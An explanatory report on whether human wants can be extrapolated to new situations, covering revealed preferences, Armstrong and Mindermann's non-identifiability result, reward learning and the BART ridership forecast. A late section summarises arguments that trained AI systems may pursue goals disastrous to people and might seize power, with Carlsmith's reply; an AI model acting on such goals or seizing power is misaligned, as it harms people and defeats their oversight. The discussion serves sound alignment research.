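# Whether human motivations and preferences can be extrapolated to situations never seen before

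## What would it mean to extrapolate what people want?

Extrapolating what people want means predicting their wants or choices under conditions in which nobody has yet observed them. A grocer does this on a small scale when ordering next week's bread based on what customers bought last week. It is a much larger extrapolation to infer that because people have always eaten, had children and sought status, they will continue to do so whatever happens, even once they can redesign their own bodies and appetites. Whether that inference holds depends on the evidence and on what "want" means. Economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have all worked on parts of this question, but they do not always use the same words for the same things.

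### The vocabulary

Suppose a hungry woman called Marta walks past a bakery. Hunger is a *drive*, an inborn source of motivation that operates before any deliberate choice. Sexual desire is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that feeding varies with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones, but that people can often resist these drives. So Marta could be hungry and still choose to walk on.

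She goes in and would rather have a pastry than a bread roll. That is a *preference*, a particular person's ranking of one option above another. A preference may not reveal the reasons behind it. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

A *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake and would defend on reflection. Marta cares about honesty, so when the baker gives her too much change she returns it, and she would stand by that if a friend called it silly. She also wishes she liked pastry less. This wish is a *meta-preference*, a preference about her own preferences. Philosophers often call it a "second-order preference", and their usual example is a smoker who wishes they didn't want to smoke.

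Marta tells her doctor one morning that she would pick fruit over pastry, and later that day she buys a pastry. What she told her doctor is a *stated preference*, which is based on what someone says she would choose. From her purchase, an economist can infer a *revealed preference*, which is based on what someone chose. Under the simplest rule for this inference, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chose X from a set of options that also contained Y. Stated and revealed preferences often disagree. *Nudging to donate organs* cites research on shopping which found that most consumers say they would drop a brand over child labour, but significantly fewer do. Yet for some things, economists have little except statements to go on. *Debiasing or regularisation?* (Sugden, 2022) describes how they use surveys to value goods that no market sells, such as a lower risk of accidents.

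The last of these is *biological function*, the effect on reproduction that led natural selection to favour a drive. Hunger gets people to eat, and *The fitness costs and benefits of hunter-gatherer locomotor engagement* calls food energy perhaps the most obvious fitness benefit, because people need a surplus of it to stay fertile, healthy and alive. This function helps to explain why hunger exists, but it doesn't determine what a hungry person wants, and Marta is not thinking about her fertility.

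### What people will do, and what they really want

Extrapolating what people want to a new situation can mean predicting what they would do there, or setting a standard for what they really want, as opposed to what they happen to choose. Writers often confuse the two, and the answers can differ even in familiar cases. It is easy to predict that a smoker will light up after dinner, but watching her smoke does not settle whether she really wants the cigarette.

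In an example from Sugden, someone unexpectedly wins a competition and can take either €100 for certain or a fifty-fifty gamble between nothing and €250. She can think of both prizes as gains, or she can think of herself as already €100 richer, in which case the gamble risks losing €100 for an even chance of gaining €150 more. The gamble looks better when she thinks of both prizes as gains, so the same person may take it under one description and refuse it under the other. A forecaster who knows how the organisers will word the offer can predict her choice quite well, but Sugden thinks it is a mistake to ask which choice reflects her true preference. He is criticising a branch of economics that assumes people have consistent hidden preferences and explains inconsistent choices as errors. He points out that the standard theory of rational choice requires a consistent ranking, but many consistent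 rankings exist, and the theory gives no basis for picking one as hers.

What someone really wants is usually defined as her *idealised preference*, meaning what she would want if she were calm and fully informed and had deliberated thoroughly, with no mistakes in her reasoning. This definition doesn't provide a way to find the answer, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from her actual ones. There may not even be a single answer. The encyclopedia distinguishes gaps in a ranking that more thought would fill in exactly one way, gaps that a person could fill in several ways, and gaps that nothing will fill, as when she cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent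 Choice Options* describes an ongoing dispute among researchers about whether preferences exist before a choice or form during it.

Forecasting can still work despite these problems. A prediction of what someone will do can be right even when there is no fact about what she really wants. Someone can also be clear about her values while everyone, including her, mispredicts what she will do.

### The argument from features that came together

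The case against extrapolating straight from past regularities goes like this:

1. Observers record a regularity: in one situation after another, people chose things of a certain kind. In all those situations, several features of the chosen things came together.
2. New conditions pull the features apart, or give people the means to change the drive behind their choices.
3. The past choices fit each of the features equally well as the thing that people wanted. They also include no case of anyone deciding whether to keep the drive.
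4. Under the new conditions, the rival accounts of what people wanted lead to different choices.
5. So the regularity alone does not predict what people will choose under the new conditions.

In steps 3 and 4, several accounts fit all the evidence but disagree about new cases. This is called *underdetermination*, and there are formal proofs that it occurs in some settings.

A single choice can be explained by many features of the thing chosen. *Do Striped Hyenas Have a Sweet Tooth?* reports a striped hyena carrying off a honeycomb, the first evidence of a hyena consuming honey. Honeycomb tastes sweet and supplies energy from sugar and, in dry country, water. Its wax is antimicrobial, and any larvae in it are rich in protein. The paper leaves open which of these features mattered to the hyena. More sightings of hyenas with honeycombs would not help much, because every honeycomb has most of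 the same features.

A table can show how this point applies to people. The scores are invented, and the roots are wild tubers of the kind foragers dig up.

| Choice | Food | Sweetness | Calories | Order if she wants sweetness | Order if she wants calories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Honey | 3 | 3 | 1st | 1st |
| Old | Berries | 2 | 2 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Old | Roots | 1 | 1 | 3rd | 3rd |
| New | Sugar-free sweet drink | 3 | 0 | 1st | 2nd |
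| New | Plain oil | 0 | 3 | 2nd | 1st |

Someone who has only ever chosen among honey, berries and roots ranks them the same way whether she wants sweetness or calories, so more choices among those foods wouldn't show which she wants. If she were offered a sweet drink and oil, the two explanations would predict opposite rankings.

Mixed motives do not rescue the inference. Suppose that she gives sweetness a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and calories the remaining weight, so that a food with sweetness $s$ and calories $c$ is worth

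$$U = w s + (1-w)c.$$

Every old food has $s = c$, so $U = s$ whatever the weight $w$ is, and her whole history of meals is compatible with any value of $w$. But her choice between the new drink and the new oil depends on $w$. The drink is worth $3w$ and the oil $3(1-w)$, so she takes the drink if $w$ is above one half and the oil if it is below.

Sweetness and calories don't always go together in real foods, which helps a forecaster work out which of them people want. *Tubers as fallback foods and their impact on Hadza hunter-gatherers* describes how researchers showed photographs of five foods to the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, and asked for a ranking. Honey came top and tubers bottom, with berries, meat and baobab in between. The researchers had expected tubers to rank low because they are low in calories, and Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2014), in *Honey, Hadza, hunter-gatherers,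 and human evolution*, call honey the most energy-dense food in nature. Sweetness would explain the top and bottom of the ranking about as well. But meat isn't sweet and still ranked above tubers, so sweetness can't explain the whole ranking. This doesn't show that calories do, since meat also provides protein and fat. Past choices like these, where the features don't fully coincide, are much more useful to a forecaster than their number suggests.

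That is also the best objection to the argument. Step 1 says that the features *always* came together, which is false for many human regularities. Step 2 limits the argument to cases where someone can point to an actual separation of features or an actual means of altering the drive. In other cases the ordinary inference stands, so the grocer's order is safe because the bread and the customers will be the same next week. This limit also answers a critic who might object that, since any regularity fits many rival hypotheses, the argument would undermine even sound predictions, such as that bread will feed people tomorrow.

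Under new conditions, people may behave exactly as before, but the regularity by itself is no reason to expect this. The reason has to come from physiology, experiments, what people say, or past cases that happened to separate the features.

### Three ways for a situation to be new

"Never seen before" covers at least three different things, and they do not cause the same trouble.

The mildest kind of new situation is one that adds an option. When a sugar-free drink is introduced, for example, the chooser is the same person, and "sweet" and "calorie" still mean what they did before. The obvious way to find out whether people want the drink is to offer it to them and watch what they choose. But a new option can also change how people rank the existing ones, even when that ranking seemed settled. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor chooses to stay at a friend's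 house for tea rather than go home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves in a hurry. He never wanted the cocaine, but he learned something about his friend from the offer, so staying for tea was no longer the same option.

Extrapolation is even harder when a new situation doesn't fit the concepts people use to judge it. In the short essay *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017), who researches AI and human values, asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with. Nearly everyone says no. He then asks about brainwashing people into being obedient and betraying all their former ideals, which most people say is bad. These two judgments conflict if the pleasant conversation is what brainwashes the person. Armstrong assumed that no human could do this to most other people in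 ten minutes, but thought an AI might.

People learned to approve of friendly conversation and disapprove of brainwashing in a world where the two did not overlap. Their behaviour shows that they accept conversations with strangers, and they say the same when asked. Armstrong concludes that revealed preferences, stated preferences and meta-preferences will not be enough when the two do overlap, because it is hard to tell how much people's approval depended on their understanding of what a conversation can do to them. He calls such cases model splintering. In an interview on AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he explained it as the breakdown of the concepts on which someone built their goals.

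One reader commented under *New circumstances, new values?* that no values change in this story. On this view, people have a strong and steady preference for keeping their agency. They accept ordinary talk because it doesn't threaten that agency, and they would refuse this talk if they knew what it did. Similarly, people buy fluoride toothpaste because they believe it prevents cavities, and they would stop if they lost that belief, even though they felt the same about cavities. This seems right for the plain version of Armstrong's case, but intermediate cases are harder. The same reader allowed exceptions for losses of agency that people expect to serve their long-term values, and noted that many people willingly join group events with effects like those of brainwashing. Another commenter added that religious and political movements turn people into committed activists all the time, and that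 whether this matches their real desires is largely open to interpretation. A separate reference entry, also called *Preferences*, records the objection that preferences caused by brainwashing should get no say in what counts as rational or right, but that rule doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular ten-minute talk was brainwashing.

Many ordinary words are vulnerable to this because they name bundles of features that usually occur together. Armstrong's later essay *Reward splintering for AI design* uses the example of happiness, which today goes along with smiling, a feeling of well-being, a continuous memory, and a readiness to say "I am happy". People with frozen facial muscles can't smile but can certainly be happy. It is less clear whether the word applies to someone who can't form new memories, or to a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever. If we only want to describe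 these cases, we can stretch the word or coin a new one, and the choice matters little. It matters much more when we are deciding what to promote, because ruling that people without new memories lack "true" happiness implies that others may freely sacrifice the happiness they have.

The remaining kind of novelty is a change in the person choosing. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* gives the example of an enthusiastic meat-eater who comes to love salad and despise meat, and notes that people may not foresee such changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stigler and Becker's 1977 argument that addiction, habit and fashion all fit a model in which tastes stay fixed and only prices and incomes change, but it questions whether such models can cover every case. They seem least suited to changes with a clear bodily cause, such as hormones or a drug that suppresses appetite.

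If people can change their own desires, forecasting their choices requires predicting both whether they will make the change and what they will choose afterwards. Past meals are only indirect evidence about either, because the people who ate them were hungry and could not switch off their hunger. There is also no longer a fixed standard for what someone really wants. A meat-eater would rank steak first before the change and last afterwards, and he would be sincere both times. Meta-preferences, such as a wish not to crave something, seem a natural way to choose between the two rankings because they are about which desires to have, but most people formed them when they had no easy way to act on them, and could hold them without having to give anything up.

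## Does past behaviour settle what someone wants in a new situation?

Past behaviour can greatly narrow down what someone will choose when the goods on offer stay the same and only their prices change. The economists Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian worked out by how much. They assumed only that a buyer has one stable ranking of baskets of goods, prefers more to less, and buys the best basket she can afford.

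If a shopper takes basket A when she could have afforded basket B, then A is at least as good as B for her. If B would have left her with change, A is better, because she could have had B and something extra. A record of purchases is consistent if these comparisons never contradict each other by running in a circle. For example, if her purchases show that A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, the record is inconsistent if she also bought C when A would have left her with change. Economists call this consistency condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Afriat's theorem of 1967 implies that a finite record of purchases fits some stable ranking exactly when it meets this condition. Varian showed in 1982 how to use the condition to narrow down what a buyer will do at prices she has never faced.

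### Two shopping trips and a forecast

Suppose Marta, the woman from the bakery, buys only flour and apples. On Monday flour costs €1 a kilo and apples €2. She has €10 and buys 4 kilos of flour and 3 of apples. On Tuesday flour costs €2 and apples €1, and with another €10 she buys 3 kilos of flour and 4 of apples. Each basket would have cost €11 on the other day, more than she had, so she has never chosen one when she could have bought the other, and her choices are consistent.

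On Wednesday both goods cost €1 a kilo, and she spends all of her €7. Buying 5 kilos of flour and 2 of apples would contradict her choice on Monday. That basket would have cost €9 then, and she had €10 but chose something else, so she must prefer Monday's basket. She could buy Monday's basket again on Wednesday, because it now costs exactly €7.

The same reasoning works for any basket. If she buys $x$ kilos of flour on Wednesday, she buys $7-x$ kilos of apples. To avoid a contradiction, this basket must have cost at least €10 on both earlier days:

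$$x + 2(7-x) \ge 10 \quad\text{and}\quad 2x + (7-x) \ge 10.$$

The Monday condition gives $x \le 4$ and the Tuesday condition gives $x \ge 3$, so she buys between 3 and 4 kilos of flour, and her basket lies between the two she has already bought. From two shopping trips, the forecaster can exclude six sevenths of the ways she could spend her money without guessing why she likes apples.

On Thursday the shop starts to sell dried mango, which Marta has never been offered. All three goods cost €1 a kilo and she again has €7. Her record gives no information about how much mango she will buy. To see why, write $y$ for kilos of apples and $z$ for kilos of mango, and suppose that she scores baskets by

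$$U = \min(x+2y,\; 2x+y) + kz,$$

where $k$ is how much she likes mango. This formula fits what she did on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, for instance, $x+2y$ was the amount she spent, so no affordable basket could score above 10, and hers scored exactly 10. Since $z$ was zero on both days, the formula fits equally well whatever $k$ is. On Thursday, each euro that she splits evenly between flour and apples adds 1.5 to her score, and each euro of mango adds $k$. If $k$ is below 1.5 she buys no mango, and if it is above 1.5 she buys 7 kilos. If it is exactly 1.5, any amount will do. It is the same problem as with sweetness and calories, but now the buyer is perfectly consistent and the forecaster has made no mistake.

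Not choosing an option is useful evidence of what someone wants only if the option was available. If mango had been on the shelf at €1 on Monday and Tuesday and she had not bought any, the same consistency test would require her to buy at least 3 kilos each of flour and apples on Thursday, leaving room for at most 1 kilo of mango.

Economists forecast demand for new goods, sometimes successfully, by treating each one as a combination of familiar features such as price and travel time. But they must assume they have picked the features that matter. The limits on Wednesday's basket also depend on Marta's ranking staying the same all week, so they no longer apply if she changes her own appetite on Wednesday morning.

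### A goal and a way of pursuing it

Afriat and Varian model a buyer who never makes mistakes. An observer who allows for the mistakes real people make has to infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether behaviour can reveal both. The paper was written with machines that learn human goals by watching people in mind, but the mathematics applies to any observer.

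They describe a goal as a function $R$ that gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A second function, the planner $p$, turns the goal into behaviour. It contains all of the person's reasoning, along with her biases and habits. Her behaviour $\pi$ is a complete list of what she does in each situation, and

$$\pi = p(R).$$

The observer in the model already knows the person's whole policy, $\pi$, so he can predict everything she does in that environment and would learn nothing from watching her longer. His only remaining task is to work out which goal and which planner produced that policy.

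He can't. Suppose that Marta buys a pastry every time she passes the bakery. At least three accounts of her fit:

| Account | Score for buying | Score for walking past | How she chooses | What she does | What she would do if she chose well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score | Buys | Buys |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score | Buys | Walks past |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Buys whatever the scores are | Buys | Either |

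The same construction works for any behaviour, however complicated. In the competent account, whatever the person does in each situation scores 1 and everything else scores 0. In the perverse account, the scores change sign and the planner seeks the worst option, so the behaviour stays the same. The habit account needs no goal, so any goal can be added without changing the behaviour. Every possible goal is therefore compatible with every possible behaviour.

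All three accounts imply the same behaviour, but they differ on what Marta would do if she chose well. The last column therefore describes something close to an idealised preference, since it removes her mistakes, which requires knowing which of her choices were mistakes. It could also become a forecast. If Marta acquired a device that reliably carried out her goals, she would still get her pastry if the competent account were right, and would stop getting it if the perverse account were right.

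Guessing wrong about what someone wants can do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to a helper who knows only a person's behaviour. Whatever the helper does, that behaviour is consistent with some goal by which the help is at least half as bad as the worst thing anyone could have done.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right account

Nobody believes the perverse account of Marta, but the obvious objection, that it is needlessly complicated, doesn't rule it out. Scientists constantly choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this method doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out.

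You can reproduce Marta's behaviour from any account that fits her by applying its planner to its goal, so no such account can be much shorter than a plain description of what she does. The three accounts in the table are only slightly longer than that description, because each consists of the description plus a few lines of code, such as an instruction to pick the highest score.

To give a believable account of a real person, we have to say which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person.

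Behaviour alone doesn't contain the information needed to identify the believable account of what someone wants. That information depends on judgements about what counts as rational, and people disagree about these. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. Participants in a study of a famous puzzle about gambles disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Because the believable account has to include such judgements, it is probably longer than the silly ones, so choosing the shortest account would mean choosing a silly one. Length also doesn't distinguish the believable account from one in which the person wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and is correspondingly bad at getting it, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a program.

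Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly accounts are nearly as short as possible and that the mirror image is about as short as the original. They only conjecture that the believable account is longer, and they call their arguments for this mostly qualitative. The proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true account of Marta is the single symbol "0", which would make it the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Such a language would not help an observer much, because he would need to know the true account before he could invent the language.

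### When the odds change

Even a perfectly competent person's choices can fit more than one goal. Suppose a bakery sells a bun with a surprise filling, sweet half the time and savoury half the time, and a plain roll that Marta scores at 0.5. She might like both fillings and score each at 1, or she might love the sweet one, at 4, and dislike the savoury one, at −2. The bun averages 1 either way, so she buys it over the roll. Now the baker starts to make nine buns in ten savoury. If she likes both fillings, the bun is still worth 1 and she keeps buying it. If she likes only the sweet one, the bun is now worth $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -1.4$, and she switches to the roll.

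Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a very general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Some actions may lead to different results in a new environment, or to the same results with different odds. If we assign those actions any values we like, there is a goal that gives them exactly those values in the new environment and still agrees with the person's true goal about the average worth of every action in the old one. So an observer who has learned only how much each action was worth to her in the old environment has no guarantee about what those actions are worth to her in the new one. The theorem requires goals that can score the results of an action as well as the action itself, which seems right for people, since they care about what their actions lead to.

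The same paper explains why this is rarely a problem in daily life. As long as the environment stays fixed, most kinds of evidence are good enough for choosing the best action, because all the goals that fit the evidence lead to the same choice. For example, a grocer can decide to stock bread without knowing why his customers like it.

### People read one another all the time

An obvious objection to Armstrong and Mindermann's result is that people infer what others want from their behaviour every day. If someone turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, you conclude that he is angry, and you are almost certainly right. The people being interpreted often confirm such inferences, which also lead to good predictions.

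Armstrong accepted all of this in a later essay and offered an explanation. Human beings have roughly the same mental machinery for working out what someone wants, because evolution did not favour a different version for each person. So two observers who watch the same man reach similar conclusions about what he wants, and he reaches a similar conclusion about himself. On this view, the proof and the everyday success are compatible, because inferring wants from behaviour requires assumptions and people are born with some good ones.

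Armstrong adds that the machinery works well only in typical situations. He expects it to start failing if people can modify themselves however they like, or create strange new kinds of beings. He counts the world of *Star Trek* as more typical than seventh-century China, because its aliens are slight variations on modern people, while the Chinese of that time had very different ideas about hierarchy and good behaviour. But he thinks even seventh-century China is very typical compared with the minds that could exist.

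One commenter thought the proof had missed what values are, and compared them to computer files. A physicist could simulate every particle in a computer without mentioning a file, and the same style of proof would show that computers don't have files. People avoid this problem with a rough assumption, such as that the files are whatever appears when you click the file viewer. For values, he suggested assuming that what a person does serves her values better than most of the other things she could have done.

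This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the proof that people have no values. The assumption rules out the perverse Marta, who always does the worst thing by her own standards, and the creature of habit, for whom nothing is better than anything else. But it doesn't rule out the account on which Marta wants everything she does, including whatever she later regrets. The assumption is also least clear in new situations, because the commenter admitted that he would still have to define a "possible action", and new technology changes which actions are possible.

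### An argument between two robots

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, published a long dialogue that makes a similar argument informally. Two robots are travelling to a planet that one of them, Trapaucius, seeded long ago with simple self-copying chemicals, and where humans have since evolved. On his last visit, some 20,000 years earlier, he saw human children obeying and learning from their parents. Robots build their own children to accept correction from whoever made them, a trait they call "korrigibility", and Trapaucius thinks he saw the same trait in humans. So he expects that once he proves he is their ultimate parent, they will let him rewrite their desires and hand over at least half of their precious metals.

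Klurl replies that the children's behaviour fits many other explanations. They might love their relatives, copy adults, or respect people who know more than they do. Any of these would make a child listen to its parents some of the time, which is all that Trapaucius saw. Which explanation is right hardly matters within a family, but matters a great deal when a stranger lands in a spaceship and claims to be everyone's parent.

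Trapaucius objects that by Klurl's logic planets ought to fly off into space, since they could be following a million laws other than gravity. Klurl answers that planets follow an exact law very precisely, and that no equally simple law fits their past motion as well but predicts something else. Human children obey only sometimes, so a very specific forecast has to rest on a loose pattern. A reader pointed out that physicists did replace Newton's law with Einstein's, and the planets' orbits did not change. A forecaster can ignore rival explanations if they agree about the case at hand, and Newton's and Einstein's laws predict almost the same thing for most planets, but love and korrigibility lead to very different predictions about the spaceship.

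The robots then argue about simplicity. Trapaucius says that "korrigibility plus errors" is simpler than some unspecified mixture of instincts. Klurl replies that it only sounds simple because robots have a short word for it. Each robot carries code and many kilobytes of data that make korrigibility work, and evolution had no such ready-made concept to start from. Klurl thinks a fair comparison should count the length of the programs, not the number of words. If the evidence favours korrigibility by ten to one over each rival, he says, but there are a thousand rivals, korrigibility has only about a 1% chance of being right. Trapaucius could be confident if there were ten rivals and the evidence favoured korrigibility by a trillion to one over even the best of them.

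Klurl's case is weaker than Armstrong and Mindermann's in one respect, because he assumes that counting bits is the right way to judge simplicity, while they argue that even this fails to identify someone's goal. But his case is more hopeful because his rival explanations predict different behaviour, so an experiment could separate them. For example, Trapaucius could have sent a stranger to claim parenthood of a few children and watched what happened. No such experiment could show whether Marta is competent or perverse, because both accounts predict the same behaviour.

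Several readers thought Yudkowsky had rigged the debate. When Klurl needs an example of what might explain the children's behaviour, he picks love, imitation and respect, which readers know humans have. One critic wrote a parody in which a character worries that a random device will display 8,888,888,888. He refutes his friend's silly reasons for thinking it won't, and then it does, although refuting them gave him no reason to expect that number. Another reader defended Klurl, saying he never claims to know what humans are like, only that Trapaucius shouldn't rule out so much.

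The defence works for Klurl's negative point, which doesn't need his guesses to be right. But the critics are right that the story makes him look like a better forecaster than his arguments justify. Another reader doubted that humans would be as unhelpful as the story implies. He thought that if a robot proved it had created humanity and asked for a tenth of the iridium, it would get some, and a few people would volunteer to have their values edited. If he is right, the rival explanations still differ about the spaceship, but less sharply than Klurl needs.

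### The alien who predicted bear fat

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related point about food in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) retells it, aliens who studied human evolution would see that our taste buds led us towards digestible sources of energy. They would predict that we'd love bear fat covered in honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but we eat ice cream instead. The economist Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) paraphrases the book as saying that a taste for sucralose, a sweetener, would also have been very hard to predict.

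Ice cream is weaker evidence of failed prediction than sucralose. It is sweet and fatty, so the aliens would have been right about the kind of food and wrong only about the dish. Sucralose is a bigger failure for them because it is sweet but lacks the energy that they thought explained the appeal of sweetness. How badly a forecast fails depends on how specific it was and on which features no longer occur together in the new situation.

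Yudkowsky and Soares infer that even if we know how an AI was trained, we can predict little about what it will want outside its training, and that a superhuman AI would probably want things that are disastrous for us. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that AIs may well have strange motives, but replies that they can be safe without sharing our long-term goals, as long as they refuse to seize power in the situations they actually meet. He thinks this leaves more room for error, but still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on this with AIs smarter than people.

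### Evidence that narrows the field

Observing someone's behaviour under different conditions can reveal much more than further observations of the same kind. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of evidence reduces uncertainty when each rules out possibilities that the other doesn't. Most of the sources they studied leave similar possibilities open as long as the environment stays the same, so they suggest combining data from several environments. In the bakery, a single week with different odds would show whether Marta likes the savoury filling.

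It would be quicker to ask her to compare the fillings directly, and her answers can separate two goals that her purchases could not. Skalse and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which someone makes endless comparisons and errs more often when two outcomes are close in value. Her answers would then determine the score of everything that can happen in her environment, but leave the score of anything that can't happen there completely open. She could still be asked about imaginary outcomes, but her answer would be her own forecast, which might be wrong.

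We also need an assumption before we can treat what people say as evidence of what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, speech is another kind of behaviour, and a perverse Marta might misreport her wishes as reliably as she defeats them. It is reasonable to assume that people usually mean what they say, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing only the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values.

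Knowledge of the brain also helps, because different brain processes can produce identical behaviour. If neuroscientists found that Marta's brain compares the pastry with the alternatives before each purchase, the pure habit account would become hard to believe. The perverse account would be harder to rule out. If her brain picks the option with the strongest signal, that option could be the one she values most or the one she values least, depending on what the signal stands for. To find out, researchers would have to connect the signal to something else, such as pleasure or relief, and assume that the pleasure or relief is a sign of wanting.

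Another approach starts from evolution, and some researchers use it to try to explain apparent biases as shortcuts that made sense in the conditions our ancestors lived in. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. In this report's terms, the approach confuses what someone wants with the biological function of her drives.

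So each kind of evidence needs some assumption about how wants lead to behaviour, and it is better to state it openly. A common one is that people are rational apart from random slips, which become rarer as more is at stake. In the usual version, the chance of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{e^{\beta U(a)} + e^{\beta U(b)}},$$

where $U$ is how much the person wants each option and a higher $\beta$ means fewer slips. Suppose a smoker lights up after nine dinners out of ten. Under this assumption she wants the cigarette, and the one abstention was the slip. If we assume instead that craving distorts her choices after dinner, the nine cigarettes could be the mistakes and the abstention could show what she wants. The ten dinners are the same in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human errors are often systematic like this, and that repeated mistakes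 mislead any method that treats errors as random.

People often make assumptions about other people's preferences without noticing. Armstrong describes programmers who build a filter for clickbait, headlines that people click on but don't really want to read. They collect examples and adjust the filter until its results look right to them. Clicks don't show which headlines readers regret, so the programmers are supplying that judgement themselves, though it feels like ordinary debugging. Their judgement works because they are similar to their readers. Armstrong expects filters like this to do badly when the situation changes, since the judgements behind them are reliable only in typical cases.

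## How well have predictions from past choices held up under new conditions?

Economists have sometimes forecast demand for something new quite accurately from its familiar features. These forecasts go beyond the limits that Afriat and Varian derived from a shopper's past purchases, and they assume that people will care about each feature just as much when conditions change.

### Fixed tastes and changing prices

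Stigler and Becker (1977) make the strongest version of this assumption in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they argue, economists should therefore keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, because saying "her tastes changed" ends the search without explaining anything.

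Stigler and Becker tested this idea on habits that grow with use. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music someone hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answer that the listener wants musical appreciation, which he produces himself from time and skill. Suppose a beginner needs two hours of listening to get the appreciation a practised listener gets in one. Because appreciation takes him less time, the practised listener consumes more of it, though he cares about it no more than before.

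Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use reduces the user's ability to get euphoria from it. Suppose he starts with ten doses and ten units of euphoria. Later each dose gives him half as much, so he settles for eight units and needs sixteen doses to get them. He now uses more and enjoys it less, even though his tastes haven't changed. Stigler and Becker predict from this that a tax will reduce the use of a harmfully addictive good only a little, but will have a relatively large effect on the use of a beneficially addictive one.

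In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", George Stigler and Gary Becker admit that nobody can directly prove their thesis that tastes are stable and similar across people, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. The thesis is weak as a forecasting tool because it relies on quantities such as music appreciation and euphoria, which nobody can directly measure. An economist can describe almost any past change in behaviour as a change in some hidden price, but predicting a change requires knowing which price will change and by how much.

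Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, similarly criticizes the idea that people's later values were inside them all along. In her example, a child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist or to support a strong state that keeps the peace. Saying that the adult's view was latent in the child doesn't help predict which view it will be. Ammann also argues that nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world, so people sometimes meet situations on which they have no view. In her account, forming a view on such a situation means changing one's values.

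In many new situations, people seem able to rely on preferences they already have. A commuter who has never thought about a particular train can still rank it by how long the trip would take and how much it would cost, if she already has preferences about time and money. In the 1970s, a new railway let economists test whether commuters choose this way.

### A railway nobody had ridden

Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened around San Francisco, the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many people would take it to work. Planners at the time mostly used gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones grows with their size and shrinks with the travel time between them. McFadden (2002) says in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that it is very hard to get a useful answer about a new rail line from such a model. His team,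 whose motto was "Zones don't travel; people travel," studied individual travellers instead.

The team described each way of getting to work by features such as its cost and the time spent walking, waiting and riding. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results to get a score $V$ for each option. It then extended the formula for the smoker's random slips to more than two options, making the chance of choosing each option proportional to $e^V$. McFadden interprets the randomness as differences between people that the researcher can't see, rather than as random slips.

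Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, estimated the weights from the choices of 771 workers who drove, shared a car or took the bus before BART existed. These workers disliked a minute of walking about as much as 2.7 minutes on a bus, or as paying what they earned in 2.4 minutes. To add BART, the researchers worked out its times and costs for each person and applied the old weights. For features they hadn't measured, such as comfort, they assumed that walking to BART was like walking to a bus and driving to BART was like driving to a bus.

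McFadden gave the results for 631 people in his Nobel lecture, which appeared in Spanish as *Decisiones económicas* (McFadden, 2001):

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Shared car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast for BART had been about 15%. McFadden said his team was lucky to come so close, since the standard error of its BART forecast was 2.5 percentage points. But the model's predictions also differed between individuals in the right direction to some extent. The predicted chance of taking BART averaged 29% for people who ended up riding it and 4% for those who ended up driving alone.

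McFadden later wrote that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. Train reports that the model predicted 7.5% of workers would walk to BART, but 0.6% (four people) did. Across all ways of reaching BART, the model predicted that 12.3% would use it and 6.8% did, so the forecast was closer to the official figure than to the actual share.

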